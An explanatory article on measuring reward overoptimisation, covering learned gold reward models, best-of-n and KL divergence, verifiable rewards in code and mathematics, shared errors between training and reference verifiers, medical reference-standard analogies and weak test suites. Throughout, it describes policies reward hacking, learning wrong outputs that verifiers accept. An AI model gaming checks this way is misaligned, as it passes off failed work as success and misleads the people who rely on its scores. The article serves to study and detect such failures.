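# Can a program serve as the gold standard for measuring overoptimisation in code and mathematics?

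## What does the gold reward model do in experiments on overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation occurs when training an AI model keeps raising a score while the quality that the score stood for stalls or falls. Researchers have studied it most closely in language models, the systems that write text and computer code. They need two scores to detect it. The *proxy* is the score that training optimises. The *gold* score is the one that the experimenter treats as the truth and never optimises directly. When the proxy keeps rising and the gold score does not follow, the growing gap between them measures the overoptimisation.

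In the classic experiments, a large neural network supplied the gold score. For code and mathematics, a program seems like a natural replacement because it can run tests, compare an answer with a key or check a formal proof. Whether it can replace the network depends on the role the gold score played in those experiments.

### Reward models, policies and Goodhart's law

The model under training is the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Asking a person to judge each response would cost too much, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts. People marked the better summary in each pair, and the reward model learned from these choices by minimising −log σ(r_better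 − r_worse), where r is the score it gives a summary and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, by trial and error, to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With n = 1 there is no optimisation, and the optimisation pressure grows with n.

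Researchers measure how hard a method has optimised by how far the new policy has moved from the initial one. They usually use the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which is the average of log(π(y)/π_init(y)) over responses y that the new policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, most experimenters use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound rather than the exact value earlier work had assumed. It is close to exact when each response is very improbable, as long texts usually are.

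Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has three possible responses, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the proxy mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that the rare response has in abundance. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so a check on ordinary samples would suggest that it is informative. If we apply best-of-n to these numbers, the average true quality of the chosen response rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.81 at n = 10 and 0.47 at n = 100. At n = 100, the rare response appears in 87% of the sets of draws, and it is chosen each time because it has the highest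 proxy reward.

An inaccurate proxy does not always do this damage. If the proxy exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere, it still ranks all responses correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n then produces no decline however large n becomes. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation reaches.

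Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with weaker and stronger optimisation, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation the labellers' preference for them fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. Human comparisons give the most direct evidence of overoptimisation, but each point on a curve of preference against optimisation requires a new batch of them, and fitting a formula requires many points.

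### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by removing people from the experiment. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and declared it to be the gold standard. It came from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who had trained it on human rankings of responses to written instructions.
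2. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept a tenth aside for validation.
3. On these comparisons they trained proxy reward models of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy saw which response had won and never saw the gold scores themselves.
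4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.
5. The gold model scored the responses that came out. The team shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two short formulas fit the gold curves well:

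best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to that point.

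Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (The paper's caption to a plot of maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position, not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen only for convenience, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gold score there is 1.25 standard deviations above the initial policy. Past the peak, it falls slowly as the number of responses grows. At 22,000 responses, d is 3 and the gold score is 1.20. Losing the whole gain would require d = 5, or about 200 billion responses.

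Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula for gold scores when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is good evidence for the formula, because a formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

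β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all proxy sizes. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

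Gao and colleagues put most of the fall in gold score down to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy would not be enough to cause a fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would bring, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold score, which is half a point if the variances are equal. Part of the gain in proxy score would be noise, but the gold score would not go down. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover policies that actively manipulate the proxy, because their models were too weak to do that, and they warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models.

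### Gold by stipulation

The gold model stands in for the human labellers. The experimenters define its output as the truth, but nothing in this experiment shows that the output is right. The curves therefore measure how far an optimised policy diverges from the standard set by one network with 6 billion parameters.

One of the paper's samples shows the difference. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a high proxy score and a gold score of −0.34, which looks like overoptimisation. At n = 30,000, it picked a sentence about a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore treats the pothole sentence as a better answer than "A sponge". As Gao and colleagues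 say, scores on single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but averaging over questions would not remove a consistent bias in the gold model.

The gold reward model stands in for human labellers, and on ordinary responses such a model predicts a labeller's preferences nearly as well as another labeller would. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers and tested them on the choices of others. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. However, an overoptimisation experiment depends on how well the model scores the odd responses found by searching through 60,000 candidates, which these figures do not cover.

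Gao and colleagues name the gap between the labels and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimisation. Their setting cannot capture this gap, which they call the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. If the gold and proxy models both score padded answers too highly, a policy that learns to pad will be credited with real improvement. A gold model can also score something people like too low, and it will then record a loss that no reader would notice.

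The human data of Stiennon and colleagues show the same rise and fall, so the shape of the curve is not an artefact of replacing people with a network. But the position of the peak and the values of α and β are specific to one pair of gold and proxy reward models, and there seems to be no good reason to treat them as facts about human judgement.

### What makes a learned gold model usable

The gold model is correct only by stipulation, so its usefulness to experimenters comes largely from being much cheaper than human labelling. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. For best-of-n, they drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which is more than any team of labellers could read. Generating these 12.5 million responses and scoring them with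 both the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours on a single A100 processor.

The gold model also scores responses on a continuous scale, so a slightly worse response lowers the average slightly, and a moderate number of prompts can produce a smooth curve. The policy never receives a gold score as reward, so it has no direct opportunity to learn the gold model's particular weaknesses. Coste and colleagues add that experimenters generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

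The gold model also writes the labels from which the proxy learns. The proxy is therefore an imperfect copy of the gold model, and when their scores diverge, the experimenter knows that the copying failed because of too little data, too small a network or unfamiliar responses. With human labels, a gap could equally reflect disagreement among the labellers. Coste and colleagues deliberately reintroduced some of that disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels. Because they controlled every other part of the design, they could also test a remedy, and found that taking the lowest score from five proxies removed the overoptimisation they had seen under best-of-n.

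### Learned gold models in 2026

Researchers still use this design, with larger models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of comparison data, for which Gao and colleagues had not given a clean formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, of 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They derive that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula fits well, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fits almost equally well (0.990 of the variance explained, against 0.992). They leave a test with human preferences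 to future work.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two learned reward models to get their gold score and checked it against judges from other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. Under reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, the gold score levelled off while the proxy kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain did not appear in the gold score. Overoptimisation can therefore show up as a plateau as well as a fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell as the proxy climbed to 72%.

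*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives the most careful interpretation of such results. The paper studies creative writing, and its gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories. The judge agrees with those votes on 79% of story pairs held out from training. In one run, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1971 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.) The paper describes this as a divergence between a proxy and a learned reference, not as a loss of quality as humans would judge it. It applies the same caveat to its main finding, that judges which answer directly usually train better policies than judges which reason first. When a different learned judge compared 80 pairs of stories from these two kinds of policy, it preferred the story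 from the policy trained with a direct judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to support or refute the finding.

### When a program pays the reward

Developers have largely dropped the reward model from training in mathematics and code, though it is hard to see what could replace a learned judge in creative writing. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program checks each response and assigns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with a key, or runs the code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe of a model called Tülu 3 and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The method appealed partly because many people assumed that such a reward is hard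 to game.

The program that pays the reward, the *training verifier*, is still a proxy. It can go wrong in two directions:

- A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only test is the list 3, 8, 5. A function that returns 8 whatever the list contains will pass.
- A *false negative* is a right output that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the case of a checker that compares text character by character: if the key has "1/2", the answer "0.5" fails.

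The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Because the false-positive rate is a share of wrong outputs, even a low rate can let through many of them on a hard task. If a policy gets 20 of 1,000 attempts right, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 5% will accept 49 wrong outputs, more than twice the number of right ones. A policy that learns to produce such outputs is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task.

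Pass/fail rewards also make the earlier experiments' measure of optimisation, KL divergence calculated from n, unreliable. The verifier scores all passing responses equally, so once a sample of n responses contains one that passes, drawing more adds little optimisation pressure. Beirami and colleagues work through the simplest case, a model with two equally likely outputs, only one of which earns the reward. As n grows, the true KL divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the value given by the usual formula grows without limit. The best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues therefore cannot simply be applied to pass/fail rewards.

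The rewards themselves also don't show whether a policy is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and show that what one can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. A second source of judgement is therefore needed, and the candidate is a *reference verifier*, a separate program that stays out of training and scores the trained policy, as the 6-billion-parameter model did for Gao and colleagues. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses a faulty verifier to give the reward and a stricter one to decide which outputs are correct. It describes the strict verifier as only an operational proxy for correctness, so a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the cases generated for that evaluation.

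## What must a program get right to take the gold model's place?

A reference verifier can serve as gold in two senses. An experimenter may define the task as satisfying the program, which makes its verdicts true by definition, as the gold model's scores were for Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Or the experimenter may use the program to estimate something else, such as whether code does what its user wanted. Its verdicts can then be wrong, and someone has to show how often and in which cases.

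### Truth by stipulation and truth by estimate

Stipulating that a program defines correctness suits small, closed tasks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which have only one right answer. They kept to a task of this kind because they needed an exact checker to score the outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also uses a closed task, based on access rules that decide whether to authorise a request in each of 124,416 possible contexts. A program can go through all of these contexts and list every minimal set of reasons that would settle a decision, so it can check exactly whether a model cites the right ones. Nobody can object that such a program is wrong about the task, because the task consists only of what the program checks. But the findings hold for that task, and applying them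 to ordinary programming takes a further argument.

Most requests for code leave more open. In software testing, a *test oracle* is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting one. Elaine Weyuker described this problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). Testers usually assume that someone or something can determine whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable when no such oracle exists, or when working out the right answer would take an extraordinary amount of time. She pointed out that people write some programs because they do not know the answer.

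*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. By that standard, a real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (no false positives) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (no false negatives). According to the paper, an oracle cannot in general be both.

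The same scoring program can be an exact gold standard for one task and only an estimate for another. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, hid a small program made of four operations, such as "add 1", "double" and "square", and scored each candidate by the share of eight input-output pairs that it reproduced. This score is exact if the task is to reproduce the eight pairs, but it is an estimate if the task is to compute the same function as the hidden program, because a different function can agree with it at all eight points. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends that a study state what its independent evaluation actually measures instead of treating it as an oracle. For a test suite, this means reporting "passes these tests" and arguing separately that passing them is good evidence of correctness.

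### A learned proxy or a weaker program

Experimenters also use a reference program in two ways. In one, the program replaces only the gold model, and the proxy is a learned model. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with a deliberately shallow proxy, a regression on how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appeared in a candidate. They fitted it to 1,000 random programs per task, labelled by running them. Over 60 tasks, a single random candidate had an average gold score of 0.079, and the best of 2,048 candidates, selected by running them, scored 0.831. When candidates were selected by the regression, the gold score peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the proxy score rose throughout. Gao and colleagues found the same curve, but here anyone can recompute the gold score. In a richer set of about ten billion programs, the gold score levelled off instead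 of falling.

In the other use, the proxy is the RLVR training verifier, which is also a program, and a stricter program serves as gold. Egashira and colleagues used their exact arithmetic checker as gold and made training verifiers by adding faults to copies of it. One copy accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Outside closed tasks, the stricter program would usually be a longer test suite or a more careful answer checker.

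A reference is harder to find for the second use. A regression on neighbouring operations works so differently from running the code that there is little reason to expect both to go wrong on the same outputs. But two test suites may share an author, a reading of the task description and a model solution, and both will then miss any case the author never thought of. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar overlap, because its training verifier and its reference panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, "not ground truth", and notes that any gap between the two scores isolates errors specific to the training verifier. But a fault in the shared rubrics affects both scores and may leave no gap.

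### Five requirements

A program that serves as gold by estimate has to meet five requirements:

1. Its specification, the statement of what a correct output must do, matches what people want from the task.
2. It makes few errors in applying that specification.
3. Its error rates stay roughly the same while training changes the policy.
4. Its errors are independent of the training verifier's.
5. The policy has no access to it.

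Stipulation removes the first requirement and, if the program has no bugs, the next three. Only the ban on access remains.

A program can work perfectly and still fail the first requirement. Suppose a question asks for all solutions of x² = 9, and the checker substitutes each proposed solution into the equation. It will accept "x = 3" on its own, because 3 satisfies the equation and the checker doesn't test whether any solutions are missing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a completeness blind spot and argues that the source of the specification matters more than the quality of the checking. In traditional program verification, a person writes the specification independently of the program under test, but a language model often writes both the answer and the statement of what to check. Yin's example is a system that uses the proof checker Lean to check the steps of a mathematical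 argument. Lean determines whether each proof is valid, but a language model wrote the statements being proved.

The policy must not receive reward from the reference or be able to read its tests. The experimenter can also optimise against the reference by accident. For example, choosing the best of 50 saved versions of a policy by their reference scores is a mild form of best-of-n, so the chosen version's score will be somewhat too high. Egashira and colleagues deliberately used the exact checker to supply the reward at one training step in ten, which largely repaired the runs that had levelled off too early. Their checker had no errors for the policy to learn. An imperfect reference used in this way would become a second training verifier, and the experiment would need another gold standard.

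### What an average of passes can measure

A program that returns pass or fail lacks the gold model's continuous scale, so the experimenter must average over many outputs to get a graded curve, which shows the share of outputs that pass. If each of N outputs passes independently with probability p, the standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.4, this is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 outputs and about 3 points for 256, the number Egashira and colleagues used at each training step. They drew four outputs for each problem, and outputs for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

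Partial credit gives a smoother curve, but it changes what the curve measures. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The reward included partial credit for code that built but failed verification, so the paper describes its reward curve as progress on the verifier's signals rather than on verified correctness alone. Suppose code earns half a point if it builds but fails verification, and nothing if it doesn't build. If 100 of 1,000 outputs go from not building to building but still fail verification, the average score rises by 0.05, although no more outputs are correct.

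The average pass rate also doesn't measure differences between passing outputs. If training makes correct code slower or harder to read, the pass rate stays the same. This is a fault only if people wanted speed and readability from the task, which is again a question about the specification.

### The effect of constant errors

Let t be the share of the policy's outputs that are right. Suppose the reference verifier accepts wrong outputs at rate a, its false-positive rate, and rejects right ones at rate b, its false-negative rate. It then accepts t(1 − b) of all outputs correctly and (1 − t)a wrongly, so the share it reports is

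g = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − a − b).

If a and b stay constant, g changes by 1 − a − b times the change in t. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. With a = 5% and b = 10%, J is 0.85, so a fall of 5 percentage points in correctness lowers g by 4.25 points. g moves in the same direction as t as long as J is positive, which only requires the verifier to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold for a training verifier with random errors. In its Python coding experiments, accuracy rose during training when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

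So constant errors have little effect on the direction of the gold curve, though they can badly distort its level. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a model judge with a = 30% and b = 10%. By the formula, a policy that gets nothing right would score 30% with this judge.

Errors in the reference program can mislead an experimenter who looks at the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the training verifier is perfect and the share of correct outputs rises from 40% to 60%. A reference that rejects a tenth of correct outputs, and makes no other errors, gives scores of 36% and then 54%. The gap grows from 4 to 6 percentage points even though no overoptimisation has occurred.

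Epidemiologists use the formula in reverse, to estimate how many people have a disease from how many test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In its example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test had a false-positive rate of about 3%, and allowing for its errors cut the estimate to 2.4%. This only works if error rates measured on one group of people hold for the group under study. If the test behaves differently in two groups, each needs its own rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges, where reusing one set of error rates across several models requires an assumption it calls judge invariance. In an overoptimisation experiment, the two groups are the outputs from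 before and after training, and there is good reason to expect their error rates to differ.

### When the errors follow the policy

Suppose the training verifier accepts every correct output, and we draw 1,000 outputs from a policy before training and 1,000 after. Correct outputs fall from 400 to 350, while wrong outputs that the verifier accepts rise from 60 to 500 because the policy has learned to produce them. The proxy score therefore rises from 460 to 850 while correctness falls, which is overoptimisation.

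The experimenter sees only what the reference reports. We assume that the reference also accepts every right output and rejects every wrong output that the training verifier rejects. Its only errors are then *shared false positives*, wrong outputs that both verifiers accept. The table shows what the reference reports, depending on how many of the training verifier's false positives it shares.

| Share of the training verifier's false positives that the reference also accepts | Passes before training | Passes after training | Reported change |
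|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 350 | −50 |
| 10% | 406 | 400 | −6 |
| 50% | 430 | 600 | +170 |
| 100% | 460 | 850 | +390 |

If the reference shares 10% of the training verifier's false positives, it misses nearly all of the loss. At 50%, it shows a large gain instead. Right outputs fell by 50 and those false positives grew by 440, so if the shared proportion is s, the reported change is −50 + 440s. This becomes positive once s exceeds 50/440, or about 11%. The limit is the number of right outputs lost divided by the number of false positives gained, so it is stricter when there is more reward hacking for each right output lost. If the number of right outputs had stayed at 400, any sharing would have looked like progress.

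Sampling error makes this worse. Distinguishing a fall of 6 in 1,000 from no change, at two standard errors, would take more than 50,000 outputs from each version of the policy.

Checking the reference before training would have given little warning. Its false-positive rate on the first batch is 1% at 10% sharing (6 of the 600 wrong outputs) and 5% at 50% sharing. A reference that accepted 5% of all wrong outputs, regardless of whether the training verifier accepted them, would also pass 430 outputs before training. Afterwards it would pass about 382, a fall of about 48, which is close to the true fall of 50. The reference with 50% sharing starts with the same score and error rate but does not detect the loss.

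Training changes the mix of wrong outputs, but both verifiers stay the same. Wrong outputs of the kind that the training verifier accepts rose from a tenth of all wrong outputs before training to 77% afterwards. A verifier's false-positive rate is an average over kinds of wrong output, so it changes with the mix even though the verifier would still give any particular output the same verdict.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that a change in the mix of outputs can make even a perfect checker score badly in an audit. Success on their school mathematics problems required, among other things, an answer in a box. They audited a checker for the box by measuring how often it scored a successful output above a failed one, counting ties as half. A perfect box checker scored 0.922 before training and 0.519 after, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The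 policy had learned to use the box, so the share of failures with a box rose from 16% to 96%, and no box checker could tell those failures from successes. A drop in such an audit score is therefore weak evidence that the checker has got worse.

A verifier's false-positive rate can rise quickly during training. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the training verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range, by keeping only the part on one side of the right answer, lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome of training worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly reports that two patches to a training verifier that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Training tended to amplify tricks that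 worked on many prompts and suppress those that worked on few, so the number of errors was a poor predictor of how much they harmed accuracy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives more reason to think failures can be predicted. It used an audit of the verifier and a short pilot run to forecast what kind of failure a run would produce. The audit measured how the verifier misranked outputs and in which direction it erred. The two findings are compatible, because the audit covers the pattern of errors as well as their rate. However, the audit compared the verifier against an exact checker, which an experimenter outside a closed task doesn't have.

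These results concern verifiers used in training. The policy is not optimised directly against a reference kept outside training, so the reference's false-positive rate rises with the training verifier's only where the two share faults. But a stronger policy may also make wrong outputs harder to detect in general. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones.

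False negatives can have the opposite effect and make a gain look like a loss. The same verifier rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose that after training, a policy gets 60 fewer of the easiest problems right and 100 more of the hardest, a net gain of 40. At these rates, the verifier would pass about 60 fewer answers to the easy problems and only 51 more to the hard ones, a net loss of about 9. A change of style could have a similar effect. When Egashira and colleagues gave no reward for answers in English, one model learned to reason in Chinese. A reference program that could not parse the new style would record a collapse in performance.

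### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with a *reference standard*. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines this as the best available method for deciding whether a patient has the condition, so the standard can still be wrong. If no acceptable standard exists, the FDA advises researchers to report only how far the new test agrees with another test, since "two tests could agree and both be wrong."

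Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid fever, shows both kinds of distortion. It gives no false alarms but misses about half of all cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) collected 413 comparisons, 57% of which used blood culture as the reference. In its numerical example, a fifth of patients have typhoid, and a new test detects 80% of cases but gives false alarms in 10% of patients without typhoid. Of 1,000 patients, 200 would have typhoid, and culture would find 100 of them and the new test 160.

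If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test finds 80 of culture's 100 cases, and its measured detection rate is correct. But half of its 160 apparent false alarms are real cases that culture missed. A reference suite that rejects correct but unusual code would make a sound training verifier look hackable in the same way. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* describes this effect in 623 patient samples tested for campylobacter, a gut bacterium. The newer tests looked less accurate when culture was treated as the truth than when a statistical model allowed for the cases culture missed.

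Now suppose the new test detects everyone culture detects, because both respond to similar signs of infection. Its measured detection rate becomes 100%, though it still misses 40 of the 200 patients. Storey and colleagues think two tests for the same disease are unlikely to be completely independent, since such tests tend to rely on related signs.

Dependence between a test's errors and the reference's matters most when researchers compare two tests. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually caused only limited bias in the measured difference between two tests, but the bias was strong when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This bias would unfairly favour a short test suite if an experimenter compared it with a learned reward model as a training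 signal and used a longer suite by the same author as gold.

Checking only the cases where two tests disagree saves work but misses the errors they share. Medical researchers call this *discrepant resolution*, and the FDA advises against using its results to estimate accuracy because the method assumes that the tests are right whenever they agree. In the 1,000-output example with half of the false positives shared, both verifiers accept the same 600 outputs after training, of which 250 are wrong. They disagree about another 250, and the reference is right about all of those. Someone who checked only the disagreements would therefore conclude that the reference was excellent.

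The FDA also recommends that researchers who must construct a reference standard do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. In RLVR, the equivalent is to fix the reference before looking at the trained policy's outputs. An experimenter who adds tests for each trick they find in those outputs, without looking as hard for faults in the initial policy's outputs, will tend to exaggerate the loss.

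Having different people write the two test suites would make shared errors less likely, but it may not be enough. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that three unrelated base models (models before any reinforcement learning) already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, which the suite rewarded. How readily the suite accepted wrong outputs on a given task also correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between model families. If wrong code clusters around a few common mistakes, a second suite that misses one of them will accept a large share of the training verifier's false positives, no matter who wrote the suite.

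## How often do test suites accept wrong code or reject right code?

For code, the obvious candidate for a reference verifier is the test suite that comes with the task. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, and the suite accepts the code only if every test passes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of automatically repaired programs in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, and they call code that passes a given suite *plausible*. Plausible code may still be wrong if the tests miss some behaviours, the expected results are wrong or the testing software is faulty. In one early setup, the program under repair was the interpreter for the language PHP, and the repaired interpreter helped judge its own tests.

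### What a finite suite can miss

This Python function should report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes three sensible tests, returning true for 2024, false for 2023 and true for 2000. It fails a fourth, 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The error is a common mistake, not a trick. Three is also a realistic number of tests. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, MBPP, a popular collection of short Python exercises, averages 3.1 tests per task, and its extended version, MBPP+, averages 105.4.

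The function is wrong for 3 years in every 400. If a bug affects a share q of all inputs, k tests on randomly chosen inputs will all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, so 100 random years would miss this bug 47% of the time. A single test by someone who knew the rule about centuries would catch it. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to a suite's strength. When the possible inputs are unlimited, any finite set of tests will accept some incorrect programs. Testing can establish correctness only when it covers every input, as in the access-rule task with 124,416 contexts.

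### Early measurements, 2022 and 2023

The first widely cited error figures for these suites, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced a system that wrote programs for coding contests. From each of several datasets, the system's developers took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one accepted solution to each by hand.

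| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which the paper calls a false-positive rate, is the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, not the share of wrong solutions that were accepted. It also depends on how many attempts the model made. On CodeContests, the model had a million attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to find a wrong program that passed.

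To strengthen the tests in CodeContests, the AlphaCode team altered existing test inputs and kept each new input only if 30 known correct solutions gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. Afterwards, 4% of accepted solutions were wrong, but that is only 2 solutions in 50, so the true share could easily be above 10%. Nearly half of the accepted solutions were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limits.

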